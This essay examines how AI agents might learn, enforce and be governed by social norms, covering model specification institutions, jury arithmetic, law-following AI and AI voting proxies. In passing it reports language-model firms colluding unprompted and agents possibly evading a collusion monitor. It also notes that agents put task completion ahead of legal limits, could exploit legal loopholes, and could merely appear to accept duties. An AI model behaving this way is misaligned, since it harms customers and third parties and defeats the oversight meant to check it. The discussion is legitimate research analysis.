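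We would not say that a man respects his neighbours if he refrains from insulting them only because they would punish him. This matters in practice because some people have much less power to punish than others. The essay's small-claims case includes a supplier that the retailer depends on and another that depends on the retailer. A merely competent agent would pay the powerful supplier at once and might keep the weak one waiting, although both have the same judgment from the same court. If the community regards late payment as wrong, sanction regret counts the delay in both cases, so a compliant agent would pay the weak supplier promptly too.

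However, sanction regret measures an agent's actions and doesn't take account of its reasons. An agent that pays because its developer programmed it to scores as well as one that understands why debts matter. Payment may be all that the supplier, like most people dealing with strangers, mainly wants, but reasons help with new cases, as Ruth's did with the parking amendment. For example, an agent might be able to pay on time, but in store vouchers. An agent that understands that the supplier has wages to pay can see the problem, while one that knows only that people punish late payment has little basis for predicting their reaction. Better moral reasoning, in Lazar's sense, might therefore also make an agent better at predicting punishment.

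### AI agents as enforcers

Hadfield and her co-authors want AI agents to punish violations of norms as well as comply with norms themselves, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts the law. Firms would have less reason to obey the law if they traded more and more with agents that overlooked violations. But people learn unwritten norms from what others punish, so a mistake shared by many agents could become the norm.

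Suppose again that an action gains a person 3 points and a sanction takes away 10, so people stop doing it once others punish it more than 30 per cent of the time. Some suppliers like to criticise a political party in their emails, and 10 per cent of human buyers punish them for it. AI agents then start making 40 per cent of purchases and punish the criticism every time, because they wrongly treat it as punishable. The rate of punishment rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 per cent. The suppliers stop criticising the party, although 90 per cent of human buyers would not have punished them.

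Agents that never punish would also affect norms. If 45 per cent of human buyers punish racial insults and agents never do, the overall rate of punishment falls to 27 per cent and the insults become profitable.

Some evidence suggests that agents can move norms in this way. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which groups of language-model agents formed their own conventions and a minority of agents could shift them. It also cites one in which agents developed rules for punishing those that failed to punish. Both studies looked at societies of agents, so they don't show how people would respond. Different models may well make the same mistakes. All four models that Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated the differences between societies. When the question named no society, three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the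 United States. Agents built on such models could push many countries towards the same norms.

As a safeguard, agents could punish only what a body under people's control has classified as wrong, which is close to what Hadfield and her co-authors propose. For unwritten norms, agents would need to distinguish people's sanctions from those of other agents, or they might treat one another's mistakes as evidence of a norm. The results so far also suggest giving agents little power to punish on their own judgement, because models that copy a stranger's use of lowercase as if it were a rule could punish people for breaking rules that don't exist.

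## What institutions could tell AI agents what a community accepts?

If AI agents are to punish only what a body under people's control has classified as wrong, that body has to exist and agents have to be able to consult it. Courts and councils already classify conduct, but a court may take months to rule on a question that a purchasing agent has to settle within hours. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore propose digital institutions that agents could consult while they work. People and agents would also need a reason to follow these institutions' rulings, which police might not enforce.

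### Why anyone would follow an institution without police

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) models this problem with a seller and two buyers, here called Anna and Ben. The seller sometimes cuts corners in ways that harm one of them. If only one buyer stops dealing with him for a month, he carries on as before, but if both stop, cutting corners is no longer profitable. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other, and they have no way to agree on a plan. They also disagree about what counts as cheating. Anna sells cut flowers and thinks a delivery that comes a day late breaches the contract, while Ben sells nails and doesn't mind.

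Suppose a merchants' guild announces which acts count as breaches. Anna loses £10 a month to a seller's conduct that she considers wrong. The guild condemns the acts that account for £7 of this, so she saves £7 a month if the threat of a joint boycott deters them. But when the seller wrongs Ben, she has to join a boycott that costs her £20. Joining is worthwhile if she expects the guild's system to last at least three more months. If she thinks the guild will reverse its rulings next month, she will keep buying from the seller.

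The guild's classifications therefore have to be stable. They also have to be clear, because Anna achieves nothing by boycotting alone and needs to know that Ben will read them the same way. Someone has to settle doubtful cases, as the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The classifications have to be general, since the guild can't list every situation in advance and Anna must be able to predict its rulings on new ones. Its officers have to be neutral, because their rulings would be harder to predict if they favoured their friends. Anna also needs a chance to explain why one day matters so much for flowers, since only she knows. This open procedure also lets the guild change its classifications without making everyone think the system has collapsed.

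In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) start from the question of how law can take hold where it does not yet exist, whereas the legal philosophers who had listed similar traits started from intuitions or a moral commitment to equality or fairness. They think earlier accounts assumed the answer, either by starting with a government that can already enforce its rules or by supposing that people already want to obey. Their argument requires only that participants, human or not, pursue their goals. Their small model shows that such an order is possible and makes the traits plausible, but it does not prove that every real institution needs them.

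People may still judge the institutions they live under by whether they are fair. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield said that most people have to be able to look at an AI system's reasoning and trust that it is fair, because the system depends on their voluntary support. It would not be enough for the system to get closer to a "correct" answer.

However, this argument gives an institution reason to protect only the people whose support it needs. If Anna and Ben can deter the seller by themselves, the guild can ignore a third buyer. Hadfield and Weingast accept this and call the trait "universality" only in a qualified sense. Today, a retailer's staff can refuse to enforce a rule that they find outrageous. If AI agents enforce the rules instead, the retailer can manage without the staff and has less reason to consider their interests. After Hadfield's talk *Alignment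 is social*, an audience member raised a similar worry that institutions may drift away from people as they rely on people less. Hadfield replied that agents can follow human institutions without taking part in running them, and that people can choose whether to let them take part. Under this approach, a digital institution would need formal rules that keep people in control, because their refusal to cooperate would no longer be a reliable check on it.

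### Certificates, ratings and lists of fingerprints

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent reads the local official's message urging it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Three kinds of existing digital institution could help the agent with parts of the problem.

A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. When someone visits a bank's site, the browser checks a cryptographic certificate that the authority issued to the bank. The authority can revoke the certificate if the bank breaches security standards. Authorities could also certify that an AI agent has certain abilities or has passed a test of its behaviour, such as whether it respects legal requirements. Two agents could then check each other's certificates before doing business. Current authorities have no means of testing how an agent behaves, and someone would also have to confirm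 that the agent now running is the one that passed. Even then, a certificate could show that the message came from the official's office, but not whether the retailer may act on it.

Reputation networks collect ratings of past transactions, as online marketplaces do for sellers. If each agent had a fixed identity, a network could record its behavior over time, and other agents could avoid those with bad records. The network could also reveal patterns that a single transaction would not, such as a retailer's agent dropping suppliers whenever an official complains. But a rating is only the rater's opinion of a past transaction. A dropped supplier might rate the agent badly and the official's friends might rate it well, and the average would not show whether the agent had done wrong. An agent facing a new kind of request would also have no relevant ratings to consult.

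A hash registry holds digital fingerprints (hashes) of files that someone has already classified. Organisations such as Thorn use hashes to help online platforms find known images of child sexual abuse. The platform computes the hash of an uploaded file and checks whether it is on the list, so it does not need to judge the image again. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that parents and teachers could keep a similar list of approved materials for AI tutors, and that a registry could help agents recognise inauthentic social media posts. The method works for copies of known items, but it would be little use for judging the official's request, because he could word it in countless ways and the same words might be improper from him but proper from a labour inspector.

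### From a panel of citizens to an answer for an agent

Hadfield and her co-authors propose model specification institutions for questions that depend on judgement. These public or voluntary bodies would write behavioural standards for AI agents and rule on unclear cases. A retailers' trade association might set one up so that its members could share the work of supervising agents. Retailers could choose whether to join.

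The first step is to select people, who might serve on citizens' assemblies, expert panels, online juries and oversight boards. Hadfield and her co-authors say that democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, should determine how the institution chooses these members, much as laws govern the selection of judges and juries. In current exercises that gather public input for training, developers choose the members.

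The members then write a specification document. For the retailers, it might contain the sentence "An agent must not let political pressure affect its choice of suppliers." An agent that can reason from written text could apply this rule to the official's message without further help. It should keep the supplier and tell the retailer about the request.

Next, the institution produces examples that show how the general language applies. For instance:

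| The official's message | What the agent does | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Asks it to drop a supplier who opposed him | Drops the supplier | Not acceptable |
| Asks it to drop a supplier who opposed him | Keeps the supplier and informs the retailer | Acceptable |
| Forwards a safety recall of the supplier's kettles | Stops ordering the kettles | Acceptable |
| Recommends his cousin's firm | Gives the firm a contract without comparing prices | Not acceptable |

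Developers can train agents on these examples directly. The institution can also use them to build a reward model, a program that scores possible actions so that developers can train agents to prefer high-scoring ones. The reward model's quality depends on the examples. Without the third row, it might give a low score to anything an agent does after hearing from an official, and an agent trained with it might keep ordering dangerous kettles.

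For cases that the training doesn't settle, the agent could send a query to the institution and receive a classification within moments. The answer would depend on how the agent described the case. Suppose the supplier's prices are 2 per cent above a competitor's. If the agent asks whether it may switch to a cheaper supplier, the answer will probably be yes, even if the official's message prompted it to look for one. The institution could ask for the messages the agent had received as well as the agent's summary, although the retailer might not want to share those messages.

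### A supplier accused of unfair labour practices

Now suppose the official urges the retailer to drop a supplier because the supplier treats its workers unfairly. The sentence about political pressure still seems to apply, but the community may also expect firms not to deal with suppliers that break the law. The specification document might support either answer.

The agent could first check whether a court has ruled against the supplier. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that a state could run a service through which agents look up valid court orders. If the agent finds a final ruling, it has a reason to drop the supplier that does not depend on the official's motives. If it finds nothing, the supplier may be innocent, or its workers may have been afraid to complain. Residents may also disagree about the labour rules themselves, with some seeing the supplier's conduct as exploitation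 and others as ordinary business.

At this point, the institution could refer the case to a jury of ordinary people. But agents that deal with thousands of suppliers may send many queries. If the institution gets 1,000 queries a day and seven jurors each spend ten minutes on every query, that takes about 1,170 hours a day, or full-time work for nearly 150 people. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore suggest that the service could also return a predicted verdict from a model that the institution regularly checks against real juries' decisions.

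### When two juries disagree

Suppose 60 per cent of a community would find it acceptable to drop the supplier over an unproven accusation. If the institution draws seven people at random and each votes independently, the chance that at least four of them find it acceptable is

35(0.6)⁴(0.4)³ + 21(0.6)⁵(0.4)² + 7(0.6)⁶(0.4) + (0.6)⁷ ≈ 0.71

The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose which four, five or six jurors vote that way. The jury therefore gives the minority's answer 29 per cent of the time. If two retailers put the same case to separate juries, the chance that the juries disagree is 2 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 41 per cent. The same supplier would then lose one contract and keep the other only because different people sat on each jury, so Anna and Ben could not use such rulings to coordinate a boycott.

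Larger panels help when most people lean the same way:

| People on the panel | Chance that the majority finds the act acceptable | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 26% |
| 101 | 98% | 4% |

Larger panels help much less when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 52 per cent of people find the act acceptable, two panels of 101 people still reach opposite verdicts 45 per cent of the time. The institution could at least report the votes along with the verdict, so that an agent could refer the decision to the retailer when the result was narrow. In the original example, 48 per cent of seven-person juries split four to three.

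Another remedy is precedent, under which the first ruling governs later cases like it. Both retailers would then get the same answer, but there would be a 29 per cent chance that it was the minority's, and it would apply to everyone. If the institution waited until two juries out of three had agreed, the rule would match the majority's view 80 per cent of the time. Precedent also requires reasons. If the jurors only vote, nobody can tell whether they approved of dropping this supplier because the evidence was strong or because they think retailers may buy from whomever they like, and these reasons would lead to different answers in the next case. The jurors may also not share a reason, as with the three neighbours who voted on delivery robots.

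The institution could also allow appeals to a panel of 101. If the losing side appealed in half of all cases, whichever way the first jury had ruled, the share of final rulings that matched the majority's view would rise from 71 to about 84 per cent. However, suppliers can only appeal if they know about the ruling. When a retailer's agent consults the institution and then orders from someone else, the original supplier may notice only a fall in sales. The institution would therefore need to tell people when a ruling had affected them.

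This arithmetic leaves out discussion, which can change jurors' minds and may bring some juries closer together. It also treats the majority's view as the right answer. That makes sense if the jury is meant to report what the community accepts, but less sense if it is meant to protect an unpopular supplier.

### Who sits on the jury and what its predictions have to match

The community a jury is drawn from can affect its verdict more than its size does. Suppose 60 per cent of the retailer's customers would accept dropping the supplier, but only 30 per cent of people in the supplier's town would, because many of them work for him. A seven-person jury of customers would approve 71 per cent of the time, and a jury of townspeople only 13 per cent of the time. If each seat were equally likely to go to a customer or a townsperson, the jury would approve 39 per cent of the time. A larger jury would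 only make each group's usual verdict more likely.

No calculation can settle which group should decide. The official governs one town, the retailer may have its headquarters in another, and the supplier's factory may be abroad. An association of retailers might reasonably write standards for its own members, but those standards also affect suppliers and workers who have no say in it. A political community can require agents to follow rules on matters it does not want to leave to firms, and it can include workers and suppliers on the panels. It would still have to decide whether to include people outside its borders and which questions to leave to each firm.

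A predicted jury raises the problem of representation again, because a model predicts the verdict of jurors who never heard the case. The model may also have the same faults as the agents in earlier experiments, such as drifting towards its default opinions or making communities seem more alike than they are.

Agreement with real verdicts can be a misleading test of the model. In cases where 60 per cent of people would approve, a model that always predicts "acceptable" will match 71 per cent of real juries, while a second human jury would match the first only 59 per cent of the time. The model would therefore seem to represent the jurors better than other jurors do, even though it gives only the more popular answer and doesn't show how many people disagree. A better test would put some cases to about 100 people each and compare the model's predicted level of support with the actual level.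 A sample of that size typically measures support to within about 5 percentage points.

The institution would have to choose some of these test cases at random. If it called real jurors only when the model was uncertain, it would miss cases in which the model was confident but wrong. Human juries could hear 20 of the day's 1,000 queries, which would take about 23 hours of jurors' time if seven people heard each. The institution would need to repeat these tests regularly as opinions changed. The model itself might cause some of these changes, since people who often see agents drop accused suppliers may come to regard this as normal.

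### Experiments with institutions for agents

The most direct evidence that institutions can change agents' behaviour comes from a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two competing firms that each chose how much of several products to make. Prices fell as the firms produced more. Such firms can raise their profits at customers' expense by dividing the products between them, and earlier research had found that language models do this without being told to collude.

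The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second gave the agents a written prohibition. The third had a public set of rules that listed the legal standings a firm could have, what would move a firm from one to another, the sanctions, and how a firm could return to good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the sanctions and recorded every step in a log that nobody could alter.

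Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of those with the full institution. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. The institution did not rewrite the agents' decisions, so the agents must have responded to the rules and sanctions. But because the institution added both published rules and enforcement, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The agents may also have learned to avoid the signs of collusion that the program checked for, which were much like those the researchers used to measure it.

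This institution resembles a court with bailiffs more than Anna and Ben's guild. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), explains that its governance works only through explicit, verifiable mechanisms, without the informal social pressure that supports human institutions. The two firms didn't have to decide whether to support the institution or punish anyone for its sake. The market experiment's rules were also fixed. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), which introduced the idea, had described institutions as continuing processes that interpret and revise their own norms, unlike constitutions fixed in advance. Nobody has yet tested this kind of revision in the market.

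Enforcement may also make a community of agents less dependent on how good each model is. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) discusses GovSim, a simulated commons that does not enforce any of the outcomes on which it scores agents, and where results collapse when weaker models take part. The paper contrasts this with its own result from a shared world that enforces its rules even when the researchers replace the models acting in it. Such enforcement depends on rules that a program can check, which excludes judgments such as whether a supplier's labour practices are unfair.

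The orchard experiment by Sarkar and colleagues dealt with an earlier step, finding out which institution a group follows. They point out that sanctions may not be public, another reason norms are hard to learn from punishment alone. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield describes later work in which her group adds "altars" to simulated communities. An altar announces which acts are punishable, and it has authority only because every agent knows the others will consult it. The group is studying whether newcomers fit in more easily when a community has an altar. Hadfield suspects that the norms would be too hard to learn without one, especially where there are many silly rules.

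In all these experiments, researchers decided what counted as wrong, either directly or through their programs. Nobody appears to have tested a model specification institution in which real people rule on cases for working agents. Collective Constitutional AI tested something like the first stages of one, but had no jury to interpret the public's principles afterwards.

### Following the law instead

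A simpler proposal is to have agents follow existing law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines the version by O'Keefe and colleagues, who argue that advanced agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve their principals. They compare these agents to human agents, who must still obey the law when they work for someone else. Without this duty, a principal could benefit from harm to outsiders by having an agent do what the principal may not.

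Having agents follow the law has large advantages over creating a new institution. Legislatures, courts and appeals already exist, and in a democracy citizens can replace the people who make the laws. In another of Hadfield and her co-authors' cases, the late supplier offers to file a false report about the retailer's competitor. An agent that follows the law can refuse without consulting a jury.

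The official's request is harder because in many places a private retailer can legally buy from whomever it likes. Even if the official broke the law by asking, the retailer might not break it by agreeing. Legislators may have left such matters open on purpose, either because people disagree about them or to let firms decide for themselves. Hadfield and her co-authors consider law-following AI worth pursuing but insufficient, because the law has gaps.

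Current agents also tend to put completing a task ahead of legal limits, according to *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which introduces a test based on US copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces another test, in which success at a task conflicts with regulations, and examines the agents' steps as well as their final results. An evaluator who looked only at the results would miss failures to act, such as not asking for consent before using someone's data. Similarly, if an agent dropped the supplier and never mentioned the official's message, its final list of suppliers might look normal.

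An agent that obeys every law can still look for ways around the laws' purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI system that knows all the world's financial information and laws and has the goal of "maximum profit legally". It might find loopholes that nobody else could understand. The paper argues that the threat of sanctions can't prevent this. An agent would have to accept the law as a duty, and nobody yet knows how to build such an agent or tell it apart from one that only acts as if it accepts that duty. A model specification institution would face the same difficulty, because an agent could look for loopholes in its document too. The institution might close them sooner than a legislature could, if its juries could rule on a new loophole within days.

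### Specifications that developers write

AI companies already publish behavioural standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitutions that Anthropic uses to train its models, and developers know how to train models on them. A company can correct a mistake for millions of users at once, whereas a citizens' panel might need months to agree on new wording. Because a single text applies everywhere, two retailers are also less likely to get opposite answers than if a different jury advised each of them.

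The disadvantage is that the company decides who writes the text and who interprets it. Even if it consults the public, it chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers, and it has a commercial interest in the result. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield says a constitution makes little sense without institutions to interpret it. The US Constitution works together with rules about who may argue a case, what evidence counts, how the nine judges are appointed and how they settle their disagreements. A company's staff can settle doubtful cases among themselves, but the supplier who lost his contract has no right to argue his case to them.

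Having the public write a standard wouldn't fix all its weaknesses. Edelman and colleagues warn that vague principles need constant patching as they fail in new situations, and a citizens' panel could easily write principles that are just as vague. Example cases and reasoned rulings would make them more precise, but developers can publish those too. The main advantage of a public institution is that people outside the company could challenge a ruling and change how the institution works.

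The three approaches can also be combined. A developer's specification could require an agent to obey the law, to follow the standards of any institution its principal has joined, and to ask the principal when these give no clear answer. The agent would then keep the supplier who opposed the official, because the retailers' association forbids giving in to political pressure. But if the retailer wanted to please the official, it could leave the association, and then only the law and the developer's specification would apply.

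## What gives an AI representative authority, and who answers for it?

The retailers' association has authority over its members because they chose to join it. An agent that votes on Ruth's behalf also needs authority from her, and predicting her vote correctly doesn't give it that authority. Her sister would commit electoral fraud by posting a ballot in Ruth's name without asking, even if she voted exactly as Ruth would have. If Ruth had formally appointed her sister as proxy and the sister misunderstood her wishes, the vote would still be valid.

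A better model can't close this gap, because it only improves the prediction. It might even correctly predict that Ruth would have authorised it if asked, but nobody asked her. Ronald Dworkin made the same point when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Pitkin thought that representing people by resembling them amounts to giving information about them, which "entails neither authorization nor accountability". The political scientist Henry Farrell applies this passage to AI in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. A group that a company gathers to resemble the public can tell the company what the public might think. But the public has not asked the group to decide anything, and the group has probably disbanded by the time people hear of its conclusions.

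Predictions can still be useful without a mandate. A council could use a model to predict how residents would vote on a parking ban and treat the result like an opinion poll. The council would decide in its own name and answer for the decision. It would need the residents' authority only if it counted the predictions as their votes.

### What a mandate has to settle

A mandate has at least six elements: consent, scope, instruction, disclosure, revocation and liability. Suppose Ruth's residents' association accepts votes from agents, and hers looks for new motions every night and votes on them while she sleeps. Her mandate might say:

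| Element | What Ruth, the association and the supplier agree |
|---|---|
| Consent | Ruth switches the agent on herself, knowing that its votes will count as hers |
| Scope | It may vote on spending below £500, but not on elections or changes to the rules |
| Instruction | It follows her stated views, and asks her or abstains if they give no clear answer |
| Disclosure | It tells her how it intends to vote and why, and the association knows that an agent is voting |
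| Revocation | She can change a vote until voting closes, and switch the agent off at any time |
| Liability | They settle in advance who must put things right if the agent disobeys her |

The agent's schedule can make some of these terms worthless. If voting opens Monday and closes Wednesday, and Ruth gets a summary on Friday, she can't change the vote. Habermolt's open-ended debates allow late corrections, but a binding vote has to close. The agent could tell Ruth on Monday how it intends to vote and wait until Wednesday evening to cast the vote.

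If she doesn't reply, she may agree or may not have read the message, as with the many Habermolt users who never corrected their agents. The association could accept silence as approval for a £200 bench but require an answer before an agent commits its owner to a monthly charge.

Consent can also go out of date. Ruth may have switched the agent on in January to handle votes about bins, and by June the members may be voting on whether to sell their hall. An expiry date would force the association to ask her again. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a shareholder's proxy expires after three years unless it allows longer.

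The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. The program also has no money and cannot resign, so some person or organisation has to answer for what it does. That might be Ruth if she gave the wrong instruction, the supplier if the software failed to follow the right one, or the association if it accepted a vote outside the agreed scope. Telling these cases apart would require a record of her instructions, the version of the model and the text it had processed.

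Money is a poor remedy for a lost vote, so the association could instead promise to repeat any vote whose result might have been changed by known errors. If a motion passes by 520 votes to 480, 20 mistaken "yes" votes are enough to require a repeat, because correcting them produces a tie.

### What the law lets people hand over

British and French voters who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy, but the proxy has to be another voter. American states generally don't allow proxies in public elections. An AI agent can advise voters in all three countries but can't serve as their proxy.

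Holding an agent to account is also hard to reconcile with the secret ballot. Ruth can't prove to anyone how she voted in a public election, so a landlord who threatens her can't check whether she obeyed. But to hold an agent to account, she needs a record of its vote, and the landlord could demand to see it. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that every citizen should have an agent that votes on all legislation. In response to this problem, Lavi argues that banks and armed forces manage the security risks of digital systems, that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that they may need it less once power is widely shared. Better security might keep out a hacker, but it wouldn't stop a landlord from telling Ruth to open the app in front of him, and he could threaten her even if political power were widely shared.

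Company law is much more permissive. Shareholders have long been able to appoint proxies, and they can give instructions well before a meeting. Their votes usually depend on how many shares they own, so the law does not treat them as equals. Governance Intelligence's *The future of retail proxy voting may be standing instructions* (2026), a sponsored article, promotes advance instructions for small investors. In September 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said they would not object to ExxonMobil's plan to offer its small shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board's recommendations. The plan has several elements of a mandate, including the right to opt out. But the instruction favors the board, which shareholder votes are partly meant to keep in check.

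Associations can often make their own rules about proxies. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual that many American associations follow, rules out proxy voting unless the law or the association's own rules provide for it, because it treats membership of a deliberative body as personal. Ruth's association could therefore change its rules to admit agents. Members who disliked the change could leave, which citizens can't easily do when they dislike an election law, so small associations are a safer place to try agents.

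However, a rule that lets people appoint human proxies doesn't by itself justify letting them appoint software. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, call it "perilous" to assume that it does, because agents can act much faster than people and in coordination with one another. If a widely used model misreads a motion, thousands of votes may be cast wrongly, compared with one or two if Ruth's sister misreads it.

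### The case for political proxies

Elections give representatives very little information about what voters want. A choice between two candidates sorts voters into two groups, but people's yes-or-no views on 20 issues can combine in more than a million ways. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an extract from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, argues that AI agents could supply much of the missing information. A popular idea may fail in a referendum because of one badly worded clause, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. Agents could vote far more often, and on several versions of the same proposal.

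The agent can consult its owner instead of deciding everything alone. AI Frontiers suggests that it could guess her answer to a new question, check the guess by asking her, and use the result to learn how often it needs to consult her. Owners could choose how much error they will tolerate. Lavi would also let each citizen decide how much freedom to give her agent, and would keep a constitution that ordinary votes couldn't easily change.

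People who are usually absent from decisions have the most to gain from AI representatives, such as a neighbour who works nights and misses every meeting. Poorer people tend to vote less, and a minority that is outnumbered in every district may never elect anyone. If everyone had equal access to a good agent, the result would reflect more of these people's preferences. An agent wouldn't help a minority win a yes-or-no majority vote, but it could speak for them in discussions where they now have no representative.

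AI Frontiers also suggests agents for children, animals and future generations. These groups can't give an agent a mandate or correct it when it misrepresents them. Someone else has to write its instructions, and that person really speaks for them. Such an agent could still argue their case in a meeting, much as a guardian does for a child in court. But if it could vote, the person who wrote its instructions would in effect have two votes.

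### Would the losing side accept the result?

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) judges proposals of this kind by six values that democracy serves: affirming people's equal standing, authorising those who hold power, letting citizens take part, reconciling competing interests, giving people a chance to change their views, and drawing on what many people know. It concludes that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions.

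Much of Lazar and Manuali's argument concerns the people who lose. After a majority vote, the losers have a reason to accept the result, because they understand the procedure and can see that it was followed. When a language model writes a group's consensus statement, nobody can inspect the rule that produced it. A second run may give a different answer, and nobody can rule out bias or tampering. Lazar and Manuali think the losers would have similar trouble accepting a decision by people's AI agents.

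But an ordinary count of agents' votes is as easy to follow as any other. The doubt is about where the votes came from. Suppose the parking ban passes by 520 to 480, but agents cast 300 of the "yes" votes and 180 of the "no" votes without their owners ever checking them. Among residents who voted for themselves or confirmed their agent's vote, the ban lost by 300 to 220. A driver on the losing side could reasonably doubt that most residents wanted the ban.

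If the association published both counts, he could at least see the problem. The association could also agree beforehand to hold a new vote without agents whenever the two counts gave different results. The objection therefore remains strong unless members can compare agents' votes with people's own, which makes it much weaker.

### What people lose by staying at home

Some philosophers value political participation for its own sake, as part of a good life. Lazar and Manuali add that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an agent. Lazar and Cuéllar argue that the other participants lose something too, because a majority that includes people it used to exclude has to listen to them in person. They call an agent that speaks for the excluded group only an "ersatz substitute".

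Defenders can reply that most citizens already leave legislation to politicians, so an agent takes nothing from them. This is true of people who would not have taken part anyway, but agents may also replace participation by people who would have. Suppose 30 of an association's 100 members come to meetings. When the association lets agents vote, 60 of the 70 absent members send one, but 15 of the regulars also stay home and send theirs. Votes rise from 30 to 90, while attendance falls from 30 to 15.

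The participation argument doesn't weaken the case for giving the night worker an agent, but it is a strong reason not to give agents to the 15 regulars. An association can't easily tell which members are like her and which are like the regulars. It could require everyone with an agent to attend one meeting a year, at a time the night worker can manage, though some members would find even that difficult. AI Frontiers acknowledges that people might lose the habit of democracy, and ends by calling for AI that increases their political engagement.

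### Knowledge that nobody has stored

More interviews would keep an agent's record of its owner's views up to date. But Lazar and Manuali think they would not replace facing people who disagree and changing one's mind through that exchange, which the two consider valuable in its own right.

A meeting can also bring out facts that no agent has in its memory. Suppose a wheelchair user tells Ruth's association that she can get past the parked cars, but not past the bins beside them. Every interview was about cars, so nobody had mentioned bins to an agent, and the agents would have voted accurately on parking without addressing what blocks her way. Lazar and Manuali add that political leaders sometimes propose things nobody yet wants, which a system that works only from existing preferences would not do.

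They also doubt that agents would have the "cognitive diversity" of the people they represent. This matters because of the Condorcet jury theorem, which applies to votes on questions that have a right answer. The majority of a large group, like the panels of 101 jurors, is far more reliable than one person if each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. If the agents all repeat the judgement of one model, their majority is right no more often than the model. Their majority would be right more often if each agent passed on something its owner had worked out for herself.

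This objection succeeds against a system in which agents vote on stored opinions and people never meet. It is less serious if people deliberate first and an agent votes for someone who followed the discussion but can't attend the vote. Lazar and Manuali accept that agents might one day interact in a virtual political world with some of the same benefits, but this would take much more than agents that represent people accurately.

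Lazar and Manuali concede that existing politicians often represent people badly, that agents could surely follow individual preferences more faithfully, and that the experiment is worth running, but they conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea". Politicians' failings are a reason to look for something better, but they don't show that agents would be better. Voters can also question a politician in public and remove her. Those failings give more support to agents that tell politicians what constituents think than to agents that replace politicians. Lazar and Manuali would rather use language models in the informal public sphere, for example to translate political information, simplify it, or help people find what matters to a decision.

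### Political views come from groups too

Critics and defenders of proxies both tend to start from individuals with opinions. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* describes Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han's argument that many participants in the debate about AI and democracy want "democracy without the politics". They concentrate on randomly chosen citizens who discuss a question politely and report their conclusions. In real democracies, organised groups struggle over power and resources. People form many of their political views as members of such groups, and they accept compromises partly because they expect to deal with one another again.

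ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota, shows how a group can do more than add up its members' opinions. It brings together churches, Islamic centres, childcare workers, Black barbershops and rural residents. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of ISAIAH's progressive Christians were angry, while its Muslim coalition, the barbershops and some of its rural members supported the ruling. Leaders from these groups had met regularly for years to work out what they could pursue together. The leaders negotiated again, and the groups stayed together and in 2023 helped to win a large package of social legislation.

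Agents that polled ISAIAH's members about abortion in 2022 could have reported their views accurately, but the totals would have made the coalition look as if it was about to break up. The members' willingness to stay depended on their relationships with one another, and negotiating changed what they would accept. Similarly, a tenants' group can bargain with a landlord because its members have promised to act together. If each tenant has an agent negotiate her rent separately, the group may lose its bargaining power even though every agent follows its instructions.

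Farrell and Han mainly criticise assemblies of randomly chosen people, and some of their criticism doesn't apply to proxies, because a vote by agents could include every citizen and bind the government. Many people also belong to no organised group, so nobody bargains for them now. The criticism does apply to systems that take each person's preferences as given and combine them. It applies less to a union that uses agents to consult its members between meetings. Lazar and Cuéllar similarly suggest that civil society organisations could use agents to consult millions of members and build coalitions.

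### Proxies for shareholders

Shareholder voting has some of the problems that political proxies are meant to solve, and the law already accepts proxies there. Levine (2026) explains in *The AI Will Vote the Shares* that someone with a varied portfolio can vote on hundreds of proposals a year, almost none of which will affect her finances or be decided by her vote. *Retail Influence on the Rise*, a trade newsletter article from The Optimizer, reports that individual investors held nearly 40 per cent of the shares at many large companies in 2025, but only 28 per cent of those shares were voted. Brokers, who may vote on routine matters when their clients don't, cast most of these votes.

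People who invest through a fund usually have even less say, because the fund's manager votes for them. Some managers now let investors choose from a short list of voting policies, such as one that favours environmental proposals. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, only 2 per cent of eligible investors did so. Under one proposal, about 150 randomly selected investors would discuss the moral questions and write guidelines for the fund. They would be better informed than most investors, but millions of others would not take part directly.

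*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes giving each investor an agent instead. Investor *i* has put an amount *sᵢ* into the fund, and her voting weight is her share of the total:

*vᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ*ⱼ* *sⱼ*

She describes her preferences *xᵢ* when she joins and can update them later. For a proposal *pₖ*, a language model estimates the probability πᵢ(*xᵢ*, *pₖ*) that she would support it. The fund then calculates its investors' overall support as

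Σ*ᵢ* *vᵢ* πᵢ(*xᵢ*, *pₖ*)

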